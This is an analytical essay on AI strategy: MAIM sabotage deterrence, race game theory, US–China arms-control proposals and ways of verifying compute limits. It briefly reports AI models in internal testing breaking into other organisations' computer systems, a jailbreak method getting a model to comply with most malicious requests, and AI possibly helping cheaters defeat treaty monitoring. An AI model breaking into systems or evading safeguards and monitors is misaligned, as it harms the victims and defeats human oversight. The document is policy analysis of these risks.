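MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than to MAD's deterrence by punishment, because sabotage would make a bid for superintelligence likely to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. "Prevention" is usually more accurate, since a country training an AI model is not about to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which makes sabotage self-defence.

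Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published an early critique of MAIM, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

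Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming, and it is clear who launched it. The victim's forces survive, and their retaliation almost certainly succeeds. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think each condition is missing or doubtful for AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of the seven do not matter for MAIM. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody would know who was responsible. They add that MAIM needs to last only some years, until states can agree on something more stable. The point about attribution is only partly convincing. Anonymous sabotage can stop a project, but it is a poor warning, because the victim may blame the wrong country or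 mistake the sabotage for an ordinary fault.

### When sabotage is worth the risk

A simple inequality shows what the threat depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a project would bring dominance, and *L* the loss to the rival if it did. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and carries a cost *C*, mainly the danger of escalation. A rival that compares the two will sabotage the project only if

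*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *p* is 0.5 and *C* is 20. If sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of success, it prevents an expected loss of 30, so the threat is credible. If the chance is only 30 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 15, and the rival is better off doing nothing. The table changes one value at a time.

| Situation | *s* × *p* × *L* | *C* | Is sabotage worthwhile? |
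|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (*s* = 0.6) | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The project is hardened (*s* = 0.3) | 15 | 20 | No |
| The rival thinks dominance is unlikely (*p* = 0.2) | 12 | 20 | No |
| The rival expects to lose less (*L* = 50) | 15 | 20 | No |
| The other side threatens heavy retaliation (*C* = 40) | 30 | 40 | No |

Spreading a project over many sites has a similar effect to hardening it. If an attacker must disable every site and has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one, its overall chance of success is 43 per cent with eight sites and 39 per cent with nine. In this example the attacker needs at least a 40 per cent chance of success, so the ninth site removes the threat. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

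Poor information about *p* can lead the rival to act when it shouldn't or hold back when it should. With *s* at 0.6, the rival should act if *p* is above one-third. If it estimates *p* at 0.5 when the true value is 0.1, it risks a war to prevent an expected loss of 6. If it estimates 0.2 when the true value is 0.8, it does nothing while the other country wins.

China may also have less to lose from an American lead than MAIM assumes. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal an American model, and might protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate no matter what AI the United States had. A reply under their article counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

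Fear of retaliation might also keep China from carrying out the sabotage meant to deter the United States. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Timing makes the threat still harder to maintain. Early in a project the rival may put *p* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.8, which gives 16, too little to justify the cost of 20. Later, with *p* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.6, the result is 30 and sabotage is worthwhile. Near the end *p* may be 0.9, but the project's own AI might by then protect it so well that *s* is 0.2, which gives 18. The rival therefore has a limited time to act, and if progress is fast, it may not recognize that time until it has passed.

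### Hardening and the last resort

Protecting AI projects against hackers could make missile strikes on them more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone.

With *L* still at 100, suppose a cyberattack costs 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of success, while a missile strike costs 60 and has an 80 per cent chance. At first the rival puts *p* at 0.5. The cyberattack prevents an expected loss of 25 and is worthwhile, while the strike prevents 40 and is not. If better security then cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 10 per cent, neither option is worthwhile. But if *p* later rises to 0.9, the strike prevents an expected loss of 72 and becomes worthwhile, while the cyberattack is still not. Better security has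 removed the milder option, so the rival holds off until a missile strike is worthwhile, and that could lead to war.

This is why *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that some projects should stay vulnerable. A government would find that hard to accept, since the same weaknesses would help criminals and spies. It would also have to believe that its rival was leaving its own projects equally exposed.

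### A credible threat may not deter

Even a rival certain to attempt sabotage may fail to deter the project. The RAND critics argued that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. With *p* at 0.5, *s* at 0.6 and a prize worth 100, the project has an expected value of 20. If it costs 10 to run, the country still expects to gain 10 by going ahead.

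The bid for superintelligence stops being worthwhile if the attempt also carries a risk of escalation that lowers the builder's payoff by 20. In this example, the likely loss of the project is not enough to deter the builder without the fear of war. MAIM may therefore depend on the risk of escalation that some critics regard as its main danger.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined country. The country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking its rival. If it ignored repeated warnings, the rival would at least learn how serious the country was.

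*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that states also publicly agree to punish any country that breaks an AI treaty, with penalties greater than what it gained. But nobody may be able to punish a country that has already won the race. Manheim hopes the agreement would also show a future superintelligence how to remedy the breach that created it.

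### Seeing progress and drawing a line

AI Frontiers argues that neither country can observe the other well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that had needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors. Washington could also mistake a large Chinese purchase of chips for a bid for superintelligence when China was preparing a national cloud service.

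Each government would also have to watch many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than its intelligence services could report it. The spying could cause a crisis, because a country cannot easily tell whether a foreign agent wants to measure its progress or steal its models. As in Schelling's burglar story, each side might attack because it expected the other to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that poor visibility is a danger in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotage makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that plans to attack could start a conflict by misreading a shipment of chips.

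MAIM also needs a red line, a step that would provoke sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think a country could avoid crossing one by advancing in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line, but argue that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how much damage that would take.

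The comparison with infrastructure has limits. Everyone notices when a cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity, but AI may take over research one task at a time, with people still approving the results. Research might not become fully autonomous on any particular day, and outsiders would find it especially hard to tell when it had happened. Regular talks could help by letting each government ask about changes that worry it.

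Governments would also have to change their view of what is normal, because training a large model is now a lawful business activity and firing missiles at a data centre would be an extreme act. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before anyone built a doctrine around them, and governments have seen no comparable demonstration of what superintelligence could do.

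### What survives an attack

Sabotage can delay AI progress but probably cannot stop it permanently, because developers would keep what they had learned even if a data centre were destroyed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much progress in AI comes from better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on any one site. As these improve, developers will need fewer chips to go beyond today's best models, and eventually may not need large data centres. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild what it lost or move the work elsewhere.

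Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this point directly. They come closest in saying that MAIM needs to work only for a limited time, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Whether a delay is enough depends on how governments use it. They could negotiate limits and improve safety, or build projects that are harder to attack.

### Escalation and the case for resilience

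Mazarr and the other RAND critics thought MAIM might produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other for a moment of danger that neither could identify. Such a balance would be especially dangerous during a dispute over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

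Hendrycks and Khoja attribute these dangers to building superintelligence, and MAIM is meant to control them. They argue that without agreed steps and warnings, a frightened state might go straight to preventive war. They give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry and could lose hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

This reply depends on MAIM being a correct prediction. Rules about warnings and targets would make sabotage less dangerous if governments were going to sabotage each other anyway. If they were not, adopting a doctrine of preparing for sabotage would create a new danger.

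Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is based on a different forecast, that superintelligence would arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep up its own research, and make its data centres and the rest of society harder to disrupt. Mueller, one of the original RAND critics, also favours resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which was inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

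MAIM and the RAND proposals thus give opposite advice about whether to protect AI projects. If progress is gradual, *p* × *L* stays small for any one project, so protection does little harm and reduces the temptation to attack. If a sudden leap is possible, protection could shelter a bid for dominance and give the rival a reason to strike before the work is complete. Experts disagree about which is more likely, and a government might have to choose a policy before it knows.

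### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* combines deterrence with cooperation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a purely selfish government should not race to build it. They compare what a country gains in four situations:

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
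|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back.

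Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because it makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI, that whoever controls it will abuse it, or that a frightened rival will start a preventive war. They also assign a lower value to racing alone because the leader might not achieve dominance. Others could steal from or sabotage its project, and an intelligence explosion might leave no government in control. Under the payoffs in the second row, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it should still race if its rival races.

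They say the numbers show only the order of preference, but the result depends on a tie between racing alone and both sides holding back. If racing alone were worth 3.1, racing would again be better whatever the rival did. Holding back is a safe choice only if something reduces the reward for racing alone or makes the rival less likely to race.

Deterrence could help with both, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it temporary and cannot say whether it carries a greater risk of nuclear war than racing does. Deterrence would also give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI, but governments might train their systems to defeat an adversary, which could make the systems more likely to seek power.

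Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore put more weight on cooperation. States could share safety research, require testing or agree not to build AGI until the risks were lower. Such agreements would need verification and strong penalties, and the two admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. They also warn that a country that starts racing may persuade its rival to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that national interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

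### The "suicide region"

The economist David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion about self-interest. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the formal argument.

Two countries can deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the country wins a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. In the simplest case the winner takes the whole prize, and the expected results are:

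- first country: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- second country: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan's suicide region is the range of *V* between these two values.

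Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50%, *D* is 100 and *I* is 10. Countries will race if the prize is worth more than 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. With a prize of 60, the first country can expect to lose 30 and the second to lose 50, so each would rather be first. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, countries would still race for any prize above 20, but deployment would have a positive expected value only above 1,020. The suicide region would therefore be larger.

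Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The full harm from retaliation therefore counts against striking first. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 120.

A government that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger motive to race. If it thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, the difference is worth 10 in this example, enough to cover the cost of deployment. It would then want to go first however small the prize.

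Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first country does not. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose model Tan discusses, consider governments that have not yet begun to race. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

The two results fit together if *q* is the chance that the rival would deploy, as in the earlier model of surprise attack. With a prize of 60, the losses are:

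| The country's expected loss | Rival would have waited | Rival would have deployed |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | 50 |
| It deploys first | 30 | 30 |

Deploying first makes sense only if *q* is above 30/50, or 0.6. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the threshold rises to 480/500, or 0.96. A greater danger therefore encourages restraint, as long as each government thinks the other might also wait. The danger cancels out completely only when a government is certain its rival will deploy.

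Fear of domination has the opposite effect. In Tan's simplest case, the loser gets nothing but suffers no further loss from living under the winner's power. If that further loss were 40, the expected loss from waiting while the rival deploys would rise from 50 to 70, and the original threshold would fall from 0.6 to about 0.43. Credible reassurance about how a winner would behave could therefore make restraint easier.

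Tan's model leaves out the second country's option of sabotage. Suppose sabotage works 60 per cent of the time, carries a loss of 20 and, when it succeeds, leaves both countries where they were. Its expected loss is then 40, which is better than waiting for the rival to deploy but worse than deploying first. On these numbers, MAIM would not end the race by itself.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the rewards. One would make the first country post a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal twice the cost of the catastrophe to remove the suicide region completely. Tan admits this is impossible, but a smaller deposit would still help. The other remedy would guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 45 per cent would delay deployment until the combined benefit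 to both countries justified the risk.

Tan thinks verification would calm the race while both countries were far from AGI but might make its final stage more dangerous, because a country that saw its rival about to succeed could rush out an unsafe system. Agreeing to share the gains from AGI would reduce that temptation. But such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because a country that had gained overwhelming power could refuse to share.

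Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, tries to do without a world authority that could impose such rules. A voluntary broker would help AI developers share computing power and data, charge them a fee, and spend it on safety research. This would gradually raise the chance that AGI was safe until the suicide region disappeared. But sharing would speed up AI development, and the scheme fails if too much of the supposed safety research makes AI more capable. The scheme also seems better suited to companies in friendly countries than to American and Chinese developers whose governments fear each other.

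### Washington and Beijing

Neither government appears to base its policy on MAIM. Washington's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. A presidential memorandum of 6 June 2026 was more cautious, but the restrictions described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* concern unlawful surveillance and government contractors, not foreign AI projects. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which argued for MAIM, had called on the United States to make clear its position on rivals' destabilising projects.

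Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, do not expect a sudden strategic defeat, and think that using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. But according to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026), China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure.

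Intelligence agencies may be preparing for sabotage without a public doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja note that espionage and preparing to disrupt a rival's technology are part of these agencies' normal work. Secret preparations might let a government stop a rival's project but would do little to deter one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM works only if the governments concerned already believe in it.

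## Proposals for a negotiated limit on AI, and whether it could be verified, 2023–2026

Rivals could also prevent a dangerous AI project by agreeing that neither will begin one, and proposals to negotiate are older than MAIM. In July 2023 Henry Kissinger met Xi Jinping in Beijing. That October he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs*. They thought the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, still had time to agree on limits, but perhaps not much. They warned against simply copying nuclear treaties, because companies were building AI and software is far easier to copy and hide than a missile. They wanted the two presidents to start by discussing their concerns privately, then appoint scientists and other advisers to continue the talks.

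### The case for an AI détente

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) proposed an "AI deal" that Trump could make with China while still competing hard. They assume China will build very powerful AI sooner or later, because it has the engineers and export controls can only delay its access to chips. If an American monopoly is impossible, Washington has to plan for a world in which both countries have dangerous systems.

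Brundage and Werner propose that the United States reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their survival, they might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or merge their AI companies into one national project. In the threshold model, reassurance lowers both *q*, the estimated chance of attack, and *c*, the cost of peace. For verification, Brundage and Werner suggest tracking computing power and point to the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

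In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) makes a more urgent case, comparing the present with the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. In June 2026 China had no equal to the American model Claude Mythos Preview. Truman's government held back from using its advantage, but Ferguson sees much less restraint in Washington now. Xi might therefore expect a crippling cyberattack and act first, most obviously against Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade. It could start collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave Washington to decide whether to fight over them.

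Events in the 1940s support part of this argument. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States while only the Americans had nuclear weapons, but in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, which also put pressure on Washington and left it to decide whether to fire first. China is less exposed than Stalin was, because it already has nuclear weapons and trails in AI by months. Taking over TSMC would probably not give China a working supply of chips, since the factories depend on foreign machines and parts. But it would cut off the American supply, which might be reason enough to do it.

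Ferguson proposes that the United States and China prevent everyone else from obtaining models as capable as Mythos Preview, much as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted the spread of nuclear weapons. American companies would also make a binding agreement to stop releasing increasingly advanced models to the public. China would give up more under such a treaty than the United States or the Soviet Union did under the 1968 one, because Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models and Xi has made openness part of China's appeal to other countries.

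By the summer of 2026, people inside the industry were also calling for limits. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had broken into other organisations' computer systems. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to "pace", or deliberately slow, the automation of AI research. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the emerging view was that progress might soon have to slow, but no company could risk slowing down alone.

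*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) turned the letter into an agenda for talks between the two governments. It proposed an emergency line for AI dangers, a narrow shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. None of these would limit anything by itself. The paper argues that the talks would need self-interest, not trust. An AI that escaped control and caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and Beijing probably thinks an American company is the most likely source of such an AI.

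Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause that same month, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," an argument Chinese officials could also make about the Americans.

### What Chinese authors have proposed

Qi, of Peking University, proposes a communication channel with a deliberately narrow purpose. Officials would use it after an unusual event that might involve AI to find out whether the event was real, spreading or faked. They would agree beforehand on what to exchange quickly, such as the time of the incident, the sector affected, how sure they were about who was responsible and what they had done to contain it. They would leave blame for later. Qi also suggests codes of conduct for military AI and, eventually, sharing some methods for testing it.

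Chinese state television set out two conditions for talks in early September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. It said the two sides should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies, for instance through outside audits. It also raised the possibility of jointly testing, and perhaps regulating, capabilities that could cause serious harm. Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control.

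These proposals deal with accidents, conduct and testing. They do not offer a ceiling on the computing power that China may use.

### Would China accept limits while it is behind?

Ferguson argues that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but that China needs them now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree that China wants limits because it is behind, but they consider this a reason to refuse, since an agreement would slow the United States while China tried to catch up.

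Past behaviour suggests that a weaker country's response to a proposed arms limit depends on how the limit would affect the gap with its rival. The Soviet Union wanted to abolish nuclear bombs when it had none, but would not freeze its missile force while it was smaller than the American one. China refuses nuclear ceilings for the same reason, but in 1996 it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which neither it nor the United States has ratified. China had carried out only 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, but it had already tested the designs it most needed, and the ban also kept the United States from testing new ones.

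Suppose American companies can carry out training runs ten times as large as Chinese ones. A freeze would preserve that ratio, so China would probably refuse it. An equal ceiling at the Chinese level would require the United States to give up nine-tenths of its capacity. An equal ceiling at the present American level would let China grow tenfold while the United States could not grow at all. China could happily accept that last arrangement, which is the one Dodge and Hochberg fear.

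Ferguson is probably right that China has a reason to talk, but it might not sign a limit that kept it in second place. Its models trail American ones by only about seven months, so it may see little risk in waiting. That would change if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI was about to automate AI research and that the American lead could become permanent.

### The case against an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg object mainly that only the United States would obey a treaty, because American courts would enforce it against American companies while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. The Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* adds that China broke up much of the American spy network on its territory from about 2010, so Washington might not notice Chinese violations. It also warns that politicians who have championed an agreement are slow to admit that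 it is failing.

The Soviet record supports this objection for some agreements and not others. American satellites detected the Krasnoyarsk radar but could not expose the biological weapons programme. Distrust is a good reason to limit only what each side can check for itself. Detection is also not enough, as Dodge and Hochberg point out, because other countries knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. An AI agreement might be easier to enforce, because a country that caught its rival training a forbidden model could begin by restarting its own training, whereas Britain and France would have had to risk war to stop German rearmament.

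Dodge and Hochberg also think arms control is the wrong tool for AI. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and neither use leaves anything for an inspector to see. They say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped, and that the United States should instead deny China chips, chipmaking machines and cloud services.

Dodge and Hochberg are right about uses, but their alternative, export controls, undermines their argument about computing power. Export controls are also an attempt to cap China's compute, and officials have to track chips to enforce them. Dodge and Hochberg describe how badly this works today. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Poor tracking would weaken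 a treaty too, but under a treaty China would at least have agreed to let inspectors in. They also cite estimates that the American hold on the supply chain will last only another five to ten years, which is an argument for bargaining with it while it lasts.

A different objection is that the American lead is the best safeguard. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argued that companies in a close race release models before testing them properly, and that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States were far ahead. As evidence that Chinese developers take less care, it reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In a government test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek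 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Those figures are good evidence that the Chinese models had weaker safeguards. They do not show that a longer lead would make American companies more careful, since those companies also race one another, and the July 2026 break-ins happened while the United States was ahead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors.

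The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a large lead would be as powerful or as safe as Anthropic supposes. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, Ding notes that electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and supply. If AI spreads as slowly, a lead of a year or two in models will not bring military dominance, though Maven's rapid growth suggests AI may spread faster. Ding also warns that tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder, especially if verification depended on devices built into the chips. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

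In September Anthropic's chief executive put more weight on slowing down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). This is consistent with the May paper if a lead is what makes slowing down possible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules now under discussion would affect the race by only 1 or 2 per cent.

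### What inspectors can and cannot see

AI chips are physical objects that few companies know how to make. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three firms supply the specialized memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into monitoring the chips that countries have declared, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are feasible, because inspectors can follow each chip from the factory and, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole building, but finding hidden chips is the weak point.

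Large data centres can be recognised by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the company's leading model in 2023, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled machines as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones.

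Ownership records could help verify a limit on AI. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They warn that a government trying hard to hide a site might be able to conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Some of the most important things to verify leave no physical trace. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive. A better training method may be an idea in a researcher's head. A country can change a drone's software after the inspector leaves.

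Inspections to verify a limit on AI could also reveal too much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. They say civilian and military AI look alike, so checking for military work would mean opening up code and data that reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets. By contrast, nuclear inspectors could visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks. This is a strong argument against inspecting software, but a weaker one against counting chips, measuring their electricity use and monitoring the traffic between them, which reveal much less about what a model can do.

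*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines devices on the chip, devices outside it and methods that rely on people, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. The main tools proposed in 2025 and 2026 are at very different stages:

| Tool | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use, but unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
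| Registry of chips from factory to data centre | Where new chips go | Feasible with so few manufacturers, but no international one exists |
| Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras | Whether declared chips are present or switched off | Familiar from nuclear inspections, but needs consent |
| Network and power sensors | Whether chips are training a large model | Needs testing against deliberate evasion |
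| Security features on chips | What a chip has run, or a limit on what it can run | Older chips lack them, and owners may tamper with them |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | Whether the declaration was true | Still a research problem, partly because of secret data |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and secret research | Usable now, but risky for informants in China |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility study from April 2026, calls hardware-level controls technically feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because secret data centres are difficult to find. It also warns that some tools need years of research before anyone can rely on them, and that very capable AI might help a party that is cheating to defeat them.

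### A training run that keeps shrinking

A treaty might ban any training run of 10²⁷ operations or more. One chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so finishing a run of that size in 90 days would take about 320,000 chips. At roughly a kilowatt each, including cooling, they would draw as much power as a small city.

Training methods also improve, so that fewer operations produce an equally capable model. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which is nearly threefold a year. At exactly threefold a year, the numbers change as follows:

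| Years after signing | Chips needed for the same result | Power | Ceiling needed to prevent it (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 | 320 MW | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 107,000 | 107 MW | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 36,000 | 36 MW | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 12,000 | 12 MW | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

A ceiling fixed at 10²⁷ would therefore become weaker every year, even if everyone obeyed it. After three years, a run just below the ceiling could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much computing when the treaty was signed. The ceiling would have to fall by two-thirds each year to hold capability steady. Negotiators would have to write the reductions into the treaty or let a technical body set them, because a new negotiation each year would probably fail.

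Lowering the ceiling makes violations harder to detect. Soon after the third year, a prohibited run would fit in a site of fewer than 10,000 chips, which satellites cannot reliably detect. A violator could get below that size sooner by spreading the run over a year instead of 90 days. A year-long run would require about 79,000 chips if it began at the start and 2,900 if it began three years later, but it would also give inspectors more time to find them.

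Chip tracking has to begin early for the same reason. If a million chips are untraced, a violator would need about a third of them for the training run today, and it would be hard to gather that many in one secret place. After three years, the violator would need little more than 1 per cent of them.

Existing proposals differ greatly in strictness. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which specify a ceiling for training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest, with a ceiling of 10²⁴ and a coalition led by the United States and China. A 90-day training run at that ceiling needs only about 320 chips, which would fit in four shipping containers. Satellite monitoring could not enforce such a limit, so the agreement would monitor any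 group of more than 16 H100 chips.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict dangerous AI research, which would slow the decline in the number of chips the run needs. If methods improved 1.5-fold each year instead of threefold, the run would still need about 95,000 chips after three years. But inspectors would then have to check what researchers were working on, which is much harder than counting machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studying how to verify such rules could also teach people how to evade them.

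### How long a pause could last

During a pause in AI development, adding computers, like improving methods, shortens the time a country would need to catch up by cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which the two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and each worries that the other will resume in secret. Each country's total computing power doubles every six months, so after two years a cheat would have 16 times as much, which would make its research about four times as fast. The follower, which starts six months behind, would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models if it cheated at the start of the pause, but 5.7 months if it cheated after two years.

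The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the sooner it must detect it and the more it must spend on monitoring. In Gan's example, the pause lasts 18.9 months. By then, the trailing country would need just under seven months to catch up, and the necessary monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth. Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable and extends it to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents the pause from starting.

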